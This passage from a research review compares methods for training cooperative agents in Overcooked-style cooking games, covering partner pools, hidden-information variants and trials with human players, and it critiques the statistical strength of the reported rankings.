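The failure also seems to conflict with the results of Ruhdorfer and colleagues, who found that training with partly random partners helped. The test partners may explain the difference. Jha and colleagues paired the agents with others trained in the same way, so neither cook had much practice with a competent partner. Ruhdorfer and colleagues included partners who contributed nothing in their tests, where experience of working around a useless partner is valuable. Their training partners also ranged from fully random to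 fully competent, instead of always being half random.

Even if completed, the four-way comparison would measure only the value of training with a pool of partners. To test a diversity objective, researchers would have to train two pools of the same size in generated kitchens, one with the objective and one without. They would then train a final agent with each pool, using the same prediction task and the same amount of training. Both agents should be able to cook in a held-out kitchen, so a difference in their scores would be much easier to attribute to their training partners.

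## More recipes, closer interaction and hidden information

An agent may score zero in a generated kitchen simply because it never learned to cook there. Several research teams have avoided this problem by training and testing agents in the same kitchen, while making the work harder to share.

### Kitchens where the cooks depend on each other more

Wang and colleagues added two kitchens to their benchmark, Bothway Coordination and Blocked Corridor, to make the cooks interact more often.

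Bothway Coordination is a variant of Forced Coordination in which both cooks have onions and pots, but only one side has the plates and the serving tile. The cook on the other side can make soup but can't complete an order alone. Ingredients can cross the counter in both directions, so the cooks spend less time waiting for each other.

Blocked Corridor has two halves joined by a passage only one cook wide. The onions and plates are along the top of a U-shaped path, and the pot and serving tile are in the two bottom corners. If the cooks don't cooperate, one has to carry every onion from the top left to the bottom right while the other waits in a spare space on the right. They can save a lot of walking by passing things over the counters, but both have to use the same counter, and there are many to choose from. Wang and colleagues consider this the hardest kitchen in their set.

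They report larger differences between methods in these two kitchens, but show each kitchen's scores only as bar charts, without exact values. A wider spread also doesn't mean the best methods differ from each other, as the early results for Bothway Coordination showed. In Blocked Corridor, some of the spread could come from jams in the passage. Practice in unfamiliar states helped with jams in Coordination Ring, so a method could do well in Blocked Corridor without having learned to handle more conventions.

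*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) used five kitchens, including Bothway Coordination, to test an agent that keeps a record of its earlier games with the same partner. The agent did better than MEP and HSP with preference-biased partners it had not trained with. However, it had several games to learn each partner's habits, and its training data came from partners made in the same way as the test partners. Its lead is therefore weak evidence about the value of a diverse pool.

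### Five soups instead of one

Wang and colleagues also added recipes to three of the standard layouts. The full menu has five soups:

- three onions
- two onions
- one onion and one tomato
- two onions and one tomato
- one onion and two tomatoes

The soups differ in cooking time and reward. In Forced Coordination, the tomatoes are on the counter between the cooks, and in Coordination Ring they are near the serving tile. Counter Circuit was already difficult, so the researchers kept onions as its only ingredient and varied the number per soup.

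Extra recipes create a new kind of misunderstanding. When every soup needs three onions, a pot with two onions needs one more. With the larger menu, the partner's next step may be to add a tomato or start cooking straight away, so an agent that tries to help by adding a third onion can prevent the partner from making the intended soup.

The differences between methods grew significantly in these kitchens, which were also the only ones where a larger partner pool clearly improved results. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the greater number of cooperative strategies that the kitchens require.

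A simple model shows why this would matter. Suppose a kitchen has $k$ equally good ways of working, and each of the $n$ partners in a pool settles on one of them at random. On average, the share of the $k$ ways that the pool covers is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^n$$

| Ways of working | 12 partners | 24 partners | 36 partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
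| 20 | 46% | 71% | 84% |

When a task has only two strategies, 12 partners are already enough to cover both, so deliberately varying the pool adds nothing. With 20 strategies, the size of the pool and the method of varying it both start to matter. Twelve partners would cover 60% of the strategies if no two used the same one, compared with 46% by chance.

Real training runs do not choose evenly, though, as FCP's all-onion pool in Distant Tomato showed. A larger pool may repeat the same few strategies, which could be why FCP and COLE did not improve when Wang and colleagues increased the pool from their middle size to their largest. The researchers note that neither method has an explicit mechanism for making its pool more diverse.

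These results fit the diversity claim, but longer training could also explain them. Agents with larger partner pools trained for longer, from 50 million steps with 12 partners to 100 million with 36. An agent probably needs longer to learn five recipes than one, so the extra training might have helped only in the multi-recipe kitchens. FCP did not improve at the largest pool size despite its extra training, which counts against this explanation, but that comparison covers only the increase from 80 to 100 million steps. Training an agent with 12 partners for the full 100 million steps would settle the question.

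The test may also involve fewer disagreements about recipes than the menu suggests. The published list of partner preferences covers fetching onions but not fetching tomatoes, so a partner can favor tomatoes only indirectly, by disliking onions.

### Partners who change their minds about the recipe

A training pool can include every recipe and still lack partners who switch between recipes. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, tested this in a kitchen with three salads, each needing one ingredient from each cook's side. If the cooks insist on different salads, they can't finish either.

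The study compares training with fixed partners to training with partners that adapt to the agent, but it doesn't compare FCP, MEP or the other pool methods. The researchers trained five existing designs for adaptive agents with fixed partners. These agents succeeded in about 95% of episodes with fixed partners, but in only 35% to 56% with new adaptive partners. When the same designs trained with adaptive partners, their success rates with new adaptive partners rose to between 68% and 92%.

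Some of this improvement may come from familiarity, because the new partners differed from the training partners only in their random seeds. Still, two cooks who each wait for the other to choose a salad can get stuck, and an agent that has trained only with fixed partners has had no practice taking the lead. Biswas and colleagues found that their own agent learned to lead, committing to a recipe first in about 80% of episodes.

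Agreeing on a recipe is not always enough. The researchers also trained agents in pairs and then swapped partners between pairs. Even when new partners had settled on the same salad, they often failed to work together.

### When only one cook knows the order

In the original game, both cooks see the whole kitchen, so each can work out a good joint plan without being told anything. Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 to remove this advantage. A block called the recipe indicator shows which soup to make, but a cook can read it only from nearby. In their experiments, each cook could see only two squares in every direction.

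The game has two soups, each made from three of the same ingredient, and draws a new order at random after each correct delivery. Delivering the right soup earns 20 and delivering the wrong one loses 20. Without the penalty, a cook with access to everything could ignore its partner, alternate between the two soups and still average 10 per delivery. The penalty reduces that average to zero.

The random orders and starting positions matter too. If every game began and unfolded the same way, a pair could memorise one sequence of moves during training, and it wouldn't matter what either cook could see.

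There are three families of tasks, each with a simple layout and a more complex one:

- **Grounded Coordination.** One cook can see the order and the other has to make the soup. The first cook can press a button that displays the recipe to its partner for a while, but this costs some reward. The button is a grounded signal, meaning that its message is true whatever the sender intends.
- **Test-Time Protocol Formation.** There is no button, but both cooks get a signal when they deliver the right soup. They can try out a code, such as "an onion on this counter means onion soup", and use the result to check whether they understood each other.
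- **Demo Cook.** There is neither a button nor a delivery signal. The cook who knows the order can show it by putting the right ingredient in the pot, and the other has to take the hint.

Agents trained by self-play tend to invent signals that carry no penalty, such as leaving an ingredient on the middle counter. An agent from another training run may take the same signal to mean the other soup and keep delivering the wrong one, which can push the average score below zero.

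Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents per method. The table shows cross-play means and standard deviations. "Restarts" is the method from their experiment on the standard layouts.

| Layout | Self-play | Restarts | Other-play | FCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | −55 ± 124 | −17 ± 115 | 4 ± 73 | 46 ± 47 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | −12 ± 75 | −16 ± 65 | −9 ± 21 | 6 ± 46 |
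| Test-Time Simple | −81 ± 99 | −55 ± 103 | −3 ± 51 | 6 ± 29 |
| Test-Time Wide | −30 ± 96 | −12 ± 72 | −11 ± 42 | 23 ± 40 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 36 ± 82 | 112 ± 50 | 47 ± 48 | 1 ± 25 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 40 ± 61 | 60 ± 60 | 62 ± 53 | 13 ± 28 |

The self-play agents averaged between 145 and 195 when paired with copies of themselves, so they had learned to do the tasks. Restarts helped a lot in Demo Cook Simple, which suggests that unfamiliar states still cause part of the problem there. They made almost no difference in Grounded Coordination Ring, and they barely changed the gap between self-play and cross-play in Demo Cook Wide.

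FCP came first in four of the six layouts, but this is weak evidence for partner pools. Other-play was second each time, and FCP's lead over it was always smaller than either method's standard deviation. The winning scores were also very low. An average of 6 is barely better than the 0 that a pair scores by delivering nothing. FCP may have come first in some layouts mostly because its agents made fewer wrong deliveries.

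FCP came last in both Demo Cook layouts. In the simple layout, it trailed self-play with restarts by 111 points, more than the two standard deviations combined. However, FCP agents averaged only 22 points there even when paired with copies of themselves, compared with 170 for the restarted agents. The FCP agents seem to have barely learned the task with any partner, although Gessler and colleagues note that a copy of itself is also an unfamiliar partner for an FCP agent.

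They also suggest that FCP might do better with more partners. Their pool had 24 partners from eight training runs, a quarter the size of the original FCP pool. Many signals could stand for each soup, so eight runs probably covered few of them. The earlier snapshots may have made FCP worse in Demo Cook. If an unskilled partner puts ingredients in the pot regardless of the order, the agent has a reason to ignore what its partner puts there.

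More self-play partners would probably help less in Grounded Coordination. A pair with its own penalty-free code has no reason to accept the penalty for using the button, so even a very large pool might not include any partner that uses it. The comparison doesn't include any method with a diversity objective, so it can't show whether one would solve this.

Higher scores than those in the table are possible on these tasks. Chirra and colleagues tried their coding agents on the same six layouts, using four language models. The agents had no partner pool, and their only feedback came from self-play. The researchers then paired programs from six separate runs of each model. The lowest average for any model in any layout was 120, higher than the best average in the table. Programs by different model families also worked together.

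Memorised solutions seem an unlikely explanation. One model, GPT-6 Astra, couldn't correctly name any of the six layouts, yet its programs beat all four older methods in each. But language models learn from much of the same text, so they may choose the same signals for reasons a human partner wouldn't share.

None of these OvercookedV2 comparisons involved people. Gessler and colleagues provide an interface for people to play the game but leave testing with them to future work. We therefore don't know whether the agents that coordinate best with each other would also understand a person's hints.

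### Partners who are often out of sight

The OvercookedV2 results also leave out partners with their own preferences. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) combined such partners with a limited view in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*. Their main test uses Burrito, a different cooking game, in which they limited each cook's view to a seven-by-seven window around itself.

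For each of four layouts, they trained 24 partners that liked or disliked certain jobs, such as washing plates or grilling. They then used Wang and colleagues' procedure to choose 12 whose best responses differed widely.

They compared FCP, MEP and E3T with four less familiar methods:

- ERS looks for ways to relabel the game that leave the expected score nearly unchanged, then trains an agent with relabelled partners. It extends the idea behind other-play.
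- GAMMA trains a model on games played by an MEP pool and uses it to generate new partners.
- GOAT uses the same kind of generator but searches for partners that work well with themselves and badly with the agent.
- PIP, the researchers' own method, adds two things to GAMMA. Its generator learns from a second model that sees what both cooks see, which should keep different styles of play from blurring together. Its agent also learns to predict where a hidden partner is and what it will do next.

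The table shows mean scores and standard errors.

| Method | Open | Hallway | Forced coordination | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 141.6 ± 9.6 | 57.1 ± 2.7 | 21.9 ± 6.0 | 48.3 ± 6.1 |
| MEP | 115.9 ± 10.3 | 58.2 ± 2.6 | 17.6 ± 5.8 | 51.1 ± 5.4 |
| E3T | 55.3 ± 3.6 | 44.5 ± 5.7 | 21.0 ± 4.1 | 27.5 ± 3.1 |
| ERS | 101.0 ± 7.8 | 36.6 ± 4.5 | 24.0 ± 4.3 | 48.9 ± 5.5 |
| GAMMA | 163.3 ± 10.6 | 57.7 ± 3.3 | 19.8 ± 5.3 | 48.5 ± 5.6 |
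| GOAT | 165.5 ± 10.6 | 61.5 ± 5.1 | 19.0 ± 5.3 | 77.3 ± 5.9 |
| PIP | 249.0 ± 12.2 | 78.1 ± 5.3 | 25.4 ± 8.9 | 125.8 ± 5.6 |

FCP and MEP both built their pools from eight training runs, so they are fairly well matched here. MEP's diversity objective brought no clear benefit in any layout. In Open, MEP scored 26 points lower than FCP, though that difference is less than twice its standard error. The true uncertainty may be larger, because the standard errors seem to cover variation over test games but not over repeated training runs. In the forced-coordination layout, no method clearly differed from the others.

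PIP's lead is much larger, and the researchers took the method apart in the Open layout to see where it came from:

| | Without prediction | With prediction |
|---|---|---|
| GAMMA's partner generator | 163.3 ± 10.6 | 183.1 ± 12.3 |
| PIP's partner generator | 181.6 ± 9.1 | 249.0 ± 12.2 |

The new generator raised the score by 66 points with prediction, but by only 18 without it, which is within the noise. An agent that can't keep track of its partner may be unable to benefit from more distinct training partners. This is some of the better evidence that partner variety helps, but it comes from one layout and one kind of generator.

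It is less clear that hidden information made Open hard. When Yang and colleagues trained and tested the agents with a full view of that kitchen, PIP scored 256, about the same as before, while GAMMA's score fell to 143 and GOAT's to 103. The test partners still had limited views, though, and may have stopped or searched in ways that the agents, trained with a full view, had never encountered. Open is also the layout where a partner is easiest to keep in sight, so hidden information may matter more in the other layouts.

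The researchers ran a smaller test in Overcooked, using a version of Counter Circuit with tomatoes, three mixed recipes and a five-by-five view. The agent has to work out which soup its partner wants from the contents of the pot and the dispensers the partner visits. With 12 preference-biased partners, PIP scored 402, GAMMA 350 and GOAT 326, with standard errors of 4 to 6. The test did not include FCP or MEP. PIP, GAMMA and GOAT all learned to generate partners from games played by MEP agents, so the results can't show whether that pool of agents needed a diversity objective.

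## Trials with people, and whether the ranking changes

The tests described so far all use simulated partners in place of people. Trials with people can show how well this substitution works, though they are few and mostly small.

### The early trials

Carroll and colleagues ran the first trial with people in 2019. They recruited 60 people through an online work platform and paired each with one agent for one game in each of the five standard layouts. In three of the layouts, an agent trained with a model of human play scored higher than two agents trained without human data. In the other two layouts, it did about as well as the better of those two agents. Tests with human proxies had shown the same pattern, but with larger differences.

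In the earlier trial, each person met only one agent, so nobody could compare agents. Strouse and colleagues (2021) had 114 people play 20 short games each with a shuffled series of agents and layouts, and asked them along the way which partners they preferred. Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) scored highest and people liked it best. Its training pool used no human data, yet on both measures it beat an agent trained with a model of human play, which needed recordings of people. But FCP has no diversity objective, so this trial supports training with a pool and doesn't show that deliberately varying the pool helps.

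Yu and colleagues' HSP trial had 60 volunteers, 12 in each of five layouts, which were three standard ones and the two tomato kitchens. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the agents, then played for the highest score. They preferred HSP in free play. But when they played for points on Distant Tomato, HSP no longer had the large lead over FCP that it had with the tomato script.

In each of the three trials, the researchers tested a method they had proposed, and it came out ahead on at least one measure. A ranking may change when people replace simulated partners, when the kitchen changes, or when people judge the agents by preference instead of score.

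### Do simulated partners give the same ranking as people?

Wang and colleagues ran a trial to check their benchmark of preference-biased partners against people. They recruited 152 people through a university and got usable data from 145. Each person played with seven agents on Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, for 14 games of about a minute each. The order of agents and layouts was random, and people could tell the agents apart only by the colour of their hats.

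The published comparison covers five of the seven agents. It ranks them by their scores with people and with three kinds of simulated partner:

| Layout | Partner | HSP | MEP | FCP | COLE | Self-play | Correlation with people | Correlation without self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | People | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | | |
| | Preference-biased | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
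| | Human proxy | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| | Self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Counter Circuit | People | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | | |
| | Preference-biased | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Human proxy | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| | Self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 | −0.80 |

The correlations are Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of method $i$, and there are $n$ methods without ties, then

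$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and 0 on average for unrelated rankings. On Coordination Ring, the rankings with people and with preference-biased partners differ only in that HSP and FCP swap second and third place. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the correlation is $1 - 12/120 = 0.90$. Recomputing the other values from the ranks gives the same figures Wang and colleagues published. The last column shows the correlations recalculated without self-play.

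They conclude that preference-biased partners come closest to people. On Coordination Ring, however, these partners and human proxies produced the same ranking. The advantage over human proxies comes entirely from Counter Circuit, where MEP ranked first and HSP third with the proxies, and the reverse with people.

This trial shows little sign that the benchmark inflates HSP's rank, even though HSP trains with partners much like the preference-biased ones. On Coordination Ring, HSP ranked one place higher in the benchmark than it did with people, and on Counter Circuit its rank was the same in both.

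The result for the diversity claim is mixed. MEP, which has a diversity objective, came one place ahead of FCP on Coordination Ring and one place behind it on Counter Circuit. Ranks don't show the size of either difference, and both could be smaller than the variation between training runs.

### How little five methods can prove

These correlations have a sample size of five, the number of methods, even though 145 people took part in the trial. Five methods are too few to settle whether the benchmark works. More players would make each method's average score more precise, but there would still be only five methods to compare.

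Five methods can be ranked in 120 orders, so we can calculate how often unrelated rankings would agree this well. The identical order and the four orders that swap two neighbours are the only ones with a correlation of 0.90 or more with a given ranking. Another five have a correlation of −0.90 or less. If all the orders were equally likely, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur with probability 10/120, or 0.083, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Only a perfect match or a perfect reversal would fall below the threshold, with a probability of 2/120, or 0.017.

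Including self-play makes the agreement look even better, because it ranks last with people and with all three kinds of simulated partner. Two rankings that agree on last place and order the other four methods at random have an average correlation of 0.50. The human proxies' correlation on Counter Circuit, 0.60, is barely higher.

Leaving self-play out better shows whether a test can rank the serious candidates. The self-play partners' correlation on Counter Circuit then drops from 0.10 to −0.80, because COLE ranks first and HSP last with these partners, and the reverse is true with people. The preference-biased partners still match people perfectly on that layout. With only four methods, however, even a perfect match misses the usual 0.05 significance threshold, since a perfect match or reversal would occur by chance with probability 2/24, or 0.083.

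The trial is decent evidence that tests with self-play partners can mislead, and that all the pool methods tested work better with people than plain self-play does. It is much weaker evidence that tests with preference-biased partners can distinguish between pool methods. Publishing the ranks of all seven agents would have helped. With seven methods, a correlation of 0.90 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

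### The ranking also depends on the kitchen

The ranking with people differed between the two layouts. HSP rose from third on Coordination Ring to first on Counter Circuit, while MEP fell from first to third. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.60, or 0.20 without self-play. On Counter Circuit, tests with preference-biased partners predicted the results with people better than the Coordination Ring trials with people did.

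A ranking from one kitchen is therefore a poor predictor of the ranking in another, even when people play in both kitchens. Some of the disagreement between the rankings may be noise, but the trial used the same players and the same methods in both, so differences between groups of people can't explain it.

A second trial suggests a bigger problem. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) paired students with FCP, MEP, HSP and COLE agents on Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. They recruited 36 people, five for a pilot and 31 for the final study. About two-thirds of the 36 had never played Overcooked.

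The study also tested the agents with what it calls learned models of human behaviour. These are the partners generated for Wang and colleagues' benchmark, according to an earlier version of the paper (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025). The study therefore gives a second comparison between preference-biased partners and people. The table shows mean scores, for which the paper gives no measure of spread.

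| Agent | Counter Circuit, biased partners | Counter Circuit, people | Forced Coordination, biased partners | Forced Coordination, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 100 | 76 | 200 | 57 |
| MEP | 140 | 50 | 180 | 44 |
| HSP | 160 | 41 | 180 | 61 |
| FCP | 100 | 23 | 120 | 35 |

On Counter Circuit, the rankings with biased partners and with people correlated at about −0.1. HSP came first with biased partners but third with people, as we'd expect if its training had made it familiar with biased partners. On Forced Coordination, the correlation was about 0.6, mostly because FCP came last both times. With four methods and two ties, neither figure means much by itself, but both are well below the near-perfect agreement of the first trial.

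The two trials with people also produced conflicting rankings. On Counter Circuit, Wang and colleagues ranked the methods HSP, FCP, MEP, COLE, while Biswas and colleagues ranked them COLE, MEP, HSP, FCP. The correlation between these rankings is −0.80, so any simulated test that matched the first ranking perfectly would have had the second almost backwards. Tests with self-play partners, which predicted the first ranking worst, would have had a correlation of 0.40 with the second.

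The two trials probably used different trained agents. Two laboratories that train agents with COLE may get quite different results, especially since Wang and colleagues used a simplified version of the method. The second trial was also much smaller, and without measures of spread we can't tell which of its differences are larger than the noise. Either way, knowing which method trained an agent is not enough to predict how well it will play with people. A proper comparison of simulated partners with people would need the same saved agents in both tests and several training runs of each method.

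### Does the leader in simulation also lead with people?

The trial of CEC, which trains by self-play in generated kitchens, had mixed results. Jha and colleagues recruited 80 people online, 40 for Coordination Ring and 40 for Counter Circuit. Each person played 200-timestep games with each type of agent in random order, and each game used an agent from a different training run.

CEC clearly led in simulated cross-play on the standard layouts. In the trial with people, it scored significantly higher than FCP, but E3T scored higher than CEC. The choice of layouts probably doesn't explain the change in ranking. The simulated average covered all five standard layouts and the trial used only two, but CEC was ahead of E3T on both in Kang and colleagues' separate cross-play tests.

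A more likely explanation is that cross-play pairs an agent with other agents trained by the same method. If every CEC agent tends to give way, two of them may work well together in a kitchen, but a person may respond differently. CEC had shown no clear lead when its agents were paired with agents trained by other methods.

CEC was also at a disadvantage because E3T had trained in the kitchens used for the trial and CEC had not. Jha and colleagues describe the two scores as close. They report a significance test for CEC's lead over FCP, but not for E3T's lead over CEC, so the change at the top of the ranking may be due to chance rather than a real reversal.

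Zhang and colleagues ran a similar trial of CECP, their method that adds a partner pool to training in generated kitchens. They recruited 73 people aged 19 to 72 and assigned each to Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Everyone played one 200-timestep game with an agent from each of six methods: FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, PACE, CEC and CECP. For each game, the program picked one of eight agents trained by that method.

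CECP scored significantly higher with people than the other five methods did. It had also led in cross-play and with human proxies, which is encouraging for simulated tests but doesn't show that they rank the other five correctly. This trial didn't include E3T, which had scored highest with people in the CEC trial, so we don't know whether CECP would beat it.

The trial also gave some evidence that CECP learned something about people from its simulated partners. CECP, which had practised prediction in training, predicted people's movements better than chance, and scores tended to be higher in games where it predicted them well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that skilled players are easier to predict. If so, the correlation doesn't show that good prediction caused the high scores, because a skilled player would raise both the score and the accuracy of the predictions.

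### A third player, and a reward for steering the team

Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, tested a method called Influence-Based Team Steering (IBTS) on teams of one or two people and an agent. They argue that a varied pool of training partners isn't enough when a team gets larger or has to complete many steps before earning any reward, because the agents may never discover good teamwork.

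IBTS trains an agent in three stages:

1. It builds a small pool of teams. As well as the game's reward and MEP's diversity bonus, each agent earns a bonus for actions that make a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely within the next four timesteps.
2. It trains a network to watch the last 20 timesteps of a game and estimate which team in the pool the players most resemble.
3. It trains the final agent with frozen teammates from the pool. The agent earns a bonus when the game starts to look more like one played by a high-scoring team.

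For the bonus in the last stage, let $p_t(m)$ be the estimated probability that the current game resembles team $m$, and let $S(m)$ be that team's score on a scale from 0 to 1. The quality of the current play is

$$Q_t = \sum_m p_t(m)\,S(m)$$

and the agent's bonus is half of any increase in $Q$ over the next ten timesteps. Suppose the pool has two teams, with scores of 0.9 and 0.3. If the probability of resembling the better team rises from 0.2 to 0.6, $Q$ rises from 0.42 to 0.66 and the agent earns a bonus of 0.12. If $Q$ falls, the agent gets no bonus but pays no penalty.

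The trial used Forced Coordination, Asymmetric Advantages and a kitchen called Pipeline, where an onion has to go through a longer chain of steps before it reaches a pot. Each kitchen had a two-player and a three-player version. Ten people played one-on-one with an agent, and another 20 played in pairs, with an agent as the third teammate. Everyone played all three kitchens with IBTS, MEP and the partner-generating method GAMMA. Players could not talk during the games.

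Before the trial, the researchers had tested the agents with simulated partners controlled by a language model, GPT-5-mini. They instructed it to act as an agreeable, extraverted or neurotic partner, who might be quick to help, take the lead or hesitate. Three personalities, three kitchens and two team sizes made 18 settings. The table compares the average score across these settings with the scores with people in the two kitchens for which the paper gives exact figures. All the scores include small rewards for filling pots and collecting soup, so they are higher than the usual 20 per soup.

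| Partner and kitchen | IBTS | MEP | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model partners, average of 18 settings | 187 | 134 | 159 |
| One person, Pipeline | 251 | 217 | 174 |
| Two people, Forced Coordination | 479 | 435 | 423 |

IBTS led in all three rows, so the leader in simulation again led with people. In another simulated test, with partners like those used in training, it beat MEP by 232 to 199 in two-player Pipeline. Its lead over MEP in that kitchen was about the same with people.

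Second place changed, however. GAMMA beat MEP on average with language-model partners, but MEP beat GAMMA in both of the kitchens with exact scores for people. This apparent reversal comes from comparing an average of 18 settings with only two kitchens, and Sheng and Paleja didn't test whether the difference between MEP and GAMMA was significant.

Even the evidence for IBTS is less consistent than the table suggests. The researchers planned 12 comparisons with people, testing IBTS against two rivals in three kitchens and at two team sizes. IBTS was significantly better in only four, the four in the table. The researchers adjusted for making two comparisons in each kitchen, but not for making 12 in all. With the same adjustment across all 12, only IBTS's lead over GAMMA in two-player Pipeline would remain significant. Each comparison used only ten people or ten pairs, so the study could easily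 have missed real differences in the other kitchens.

The game also waited for everyone to choose an action before moving on. A 400-timestep game took three to six minutes, compared with about a minute in Wang and colleagues' trial. The slower pace gives people time to work out what the agent is doing, so a method's ranking in this trial might not hold when people have to react quickly.

IBTS and MEP both use MEP's diversity bonus, so comparing them tests what IBTS adds to it, not the effect of diversity. The results suggest that training with a diverse pool can still be improved, but not that diversity is unimportant.

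### The highest scorer isn't always the favourite

In the CEC trial, people answered seven questions after each game, including how well the agent had adapted to them and how frustrating it was. Although E3T scored higher, people rated both CEC and a version of CEC with extra training in the test kitchen as better partners. Jha and colleagues report that the difference in ratings between E3T and the version with extra training was significant.

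The ratings on the seven questions were closely related. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a set of questions measures the same thing, was about 0.87 out of a maximum of 1. CEC's good results across the questions are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to seven, and they mostly show that people liked playing with it.

CEC also had the fewest collisions with people, and it scored too well to have avoided them just by standing in a corner. Jha and colleagues think that it learned to stay out of its partner's way, even when this meant delivering less soup, and that it adapted to people whose strategies were poor.

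Scores and preferences agreed much better in the other trials. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, CECP had the highest score, and people also rated it the most adaptable, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in the way. Wang and colleagues found that people's rankings of the agents were generally consistent with the scores.

The way Wang and colleagues collected their rankings may have contributed to this agreement. People could see the current score during each game and earn an extra payment by reaching 160 points. They then ranked the agents on cooperation. Someone who had just missed the payment might well have blamed the agent, even if it had given way to them in the corridor.

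In the IBTS trial's teams of three, participants could compare the machine with a human teammate, and they rated both. Sheng and Paleja found that people trusted the human more, even though IBTS often helped teams score well. The researchers measured trust by asking about qualities such as reliability and predictability, which a team's score doesn't directly measure.

No trial has settled whether soups served or people's preferences matter more. E3T was the better partner in the CEC trial by soups served, but preferences might matter more than a few extra soups if people can choose whether to work with an agent at all. A study of a diversity objective should report both measures, because an objective could improve one and harm the other.

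### Does a score measure cooperation at all?

A person can raise a team's score by doing most of the work, which makes a useless AI partner look helpful. Biswas and colleagues therefore tried to measure cooperation directly by counting how often one cook's action made the other's possible.

They describe each action using STRIPS, a planning language from 1971. An action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are true afterwards. An action $a_j$ by one cook and a later action $a_i$ by the other are interdependent if

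$$\text{add}(a_j) \subseteq \text{pre}(a_i)$$

where $\text{add}(a_j)$ is the set of facts that the first action makes true and $\text{pre}(a_i)$ is the set of preconditions of the second. For example, if one cook puts an onion on the counter, the other can pick it up.

An interdependence is constructive only if it meets two further conditions. The object has to contribute to the goal, so an onion must end up in a soup that the team serves. The exchange also can't be a loop, in which the giver gets the object back in the same state or the receiver had already held it in that state. This rules out two cooks who pass an onion back and forth all game, even though they are interdependent.

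The table shows the results of the trials with people. Constructive handovers per soup is the average number of handovers divided by the average number of soups. The "ignored" columns show how often the agent failed to use something the person had put down where the agent could have taken over.

| Agent | Forced Coordination, handovers per soup | Forced Coordination, ignored | Counter Circuit, handovers per soup | Counter Circuit, ignored |
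|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 4.0 | 38% | 0.5 | 70% |
| MEP | 3.9 | 40% | 0.4 | 82% |
| HSP | 4.0 | 41% | 0.7 | 81% |
| FCP | 4.0 | 37% | 0.9 | 98% |

On Forced Coordination, the score had a correlation of 0.81 with the number of constructive handovers. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score is a reasonable measure of cooperation in that kitchen. Each soup requires four handovers across the counter (three onions and a dish), so counting soups is almost the same as counting handovers. But the layout forces the cooks to exchange things, and we can't tell from the correlation whether they did so smoothly.

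On Counter Circuit, where either cook can make soup alone, the correlation was only 0.19. COLE had by far the highest score, but its teams made about half a handover per soup. FCP's teams scored lowest and made the most handovers per soup. When paired with copies of themselves, COLE and HSP both scored 120 on this layout, but COLE made about ten constructive handovers per game and HSP about two.

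Teams with few handovers may still have cooperated well. Two cooks can cooperate by using different pots, or by stepping aside at the right moment, and this measure counts neither. CEC's tendency to avoid collisions, which people seemed to appreciate, would not raise its score. People may also put an onion down to free their hands, and the measure would count this as an offer that the agent ignored.

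A scripted partner gives a cleaner test because its intention is known. Biswas and colleagues had a script put onions on the middle counter of Counter Circuit and left the agent to pick them up, cook them and serve the soup. COLE scored 36 and MEP 43, each with fewer than two constructive handovers per game. Those counts would have been about four and seven if the agents had fully played their part. HSP and FCP ignored every onion the script put out and scored zero.

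HSP's failure is surprising, because it had clearly beaten MEP when paired with Yu and colleagues' similar script. Differences between the scripts or in how the agents trained could explain the change, but neither study tested this. As with the contradictory human rankings, results for one laboratory's version of a method don't necessarily hold for another's.

Researchers could also use the measure as a training reward. Biswas and colleagues trained FCP, MEP and HSP agents with an added bonus for constructive handovers. The agents made more of these handovers while earning about the same task reward, but the researchers didn't test whether people found them better partners.

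The rule against loops seems important. When Sheng and Paleja gave agents a bonus for any handover in three-player Pipeline, the average score fell from 105 to 48. Some agents kept exchanging items to collect the bonus instead of making soup. Sheng and Paleja's own bonus, which rewards actions that make a teammate's useful response more likely, raised the average to 156.

### Which kitchens people have played in

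None of these trials put people in procedurally generated kitchens. The CEC and CECP trials came closest, because their agents had not trained on the layouts where they played with people.

| Trial | People | Kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 60 | All five standard layouts |
| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | All five standard layouts |
| Yu and colleagues | 60 | Three standard layouts, Distant Tomato and Many Orders |
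| Wang and colleagues | 145 | Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit |
| Jha and colleagues | 80 | Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit |
| Biswas and colleagues | 31 | Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit |
| Sheng and Paleja | 30 | Forced Coordination, Asymmetric Advantages and Pipeline, for two and three players |

Jha and colleagues paired people with self-play and FCP agents that had trained in only one kitchen, with a different layout from the one used in the trial. These agents couldn't do the task, and people rated them the most frustrating partners. This agrees with the scores of zero in generated kitchens, and suggests that a capable human partner can't make up for an agent that doesn't know how to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. The result doesn't show how people would rank two methods that both train agents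 in generated kitchens.

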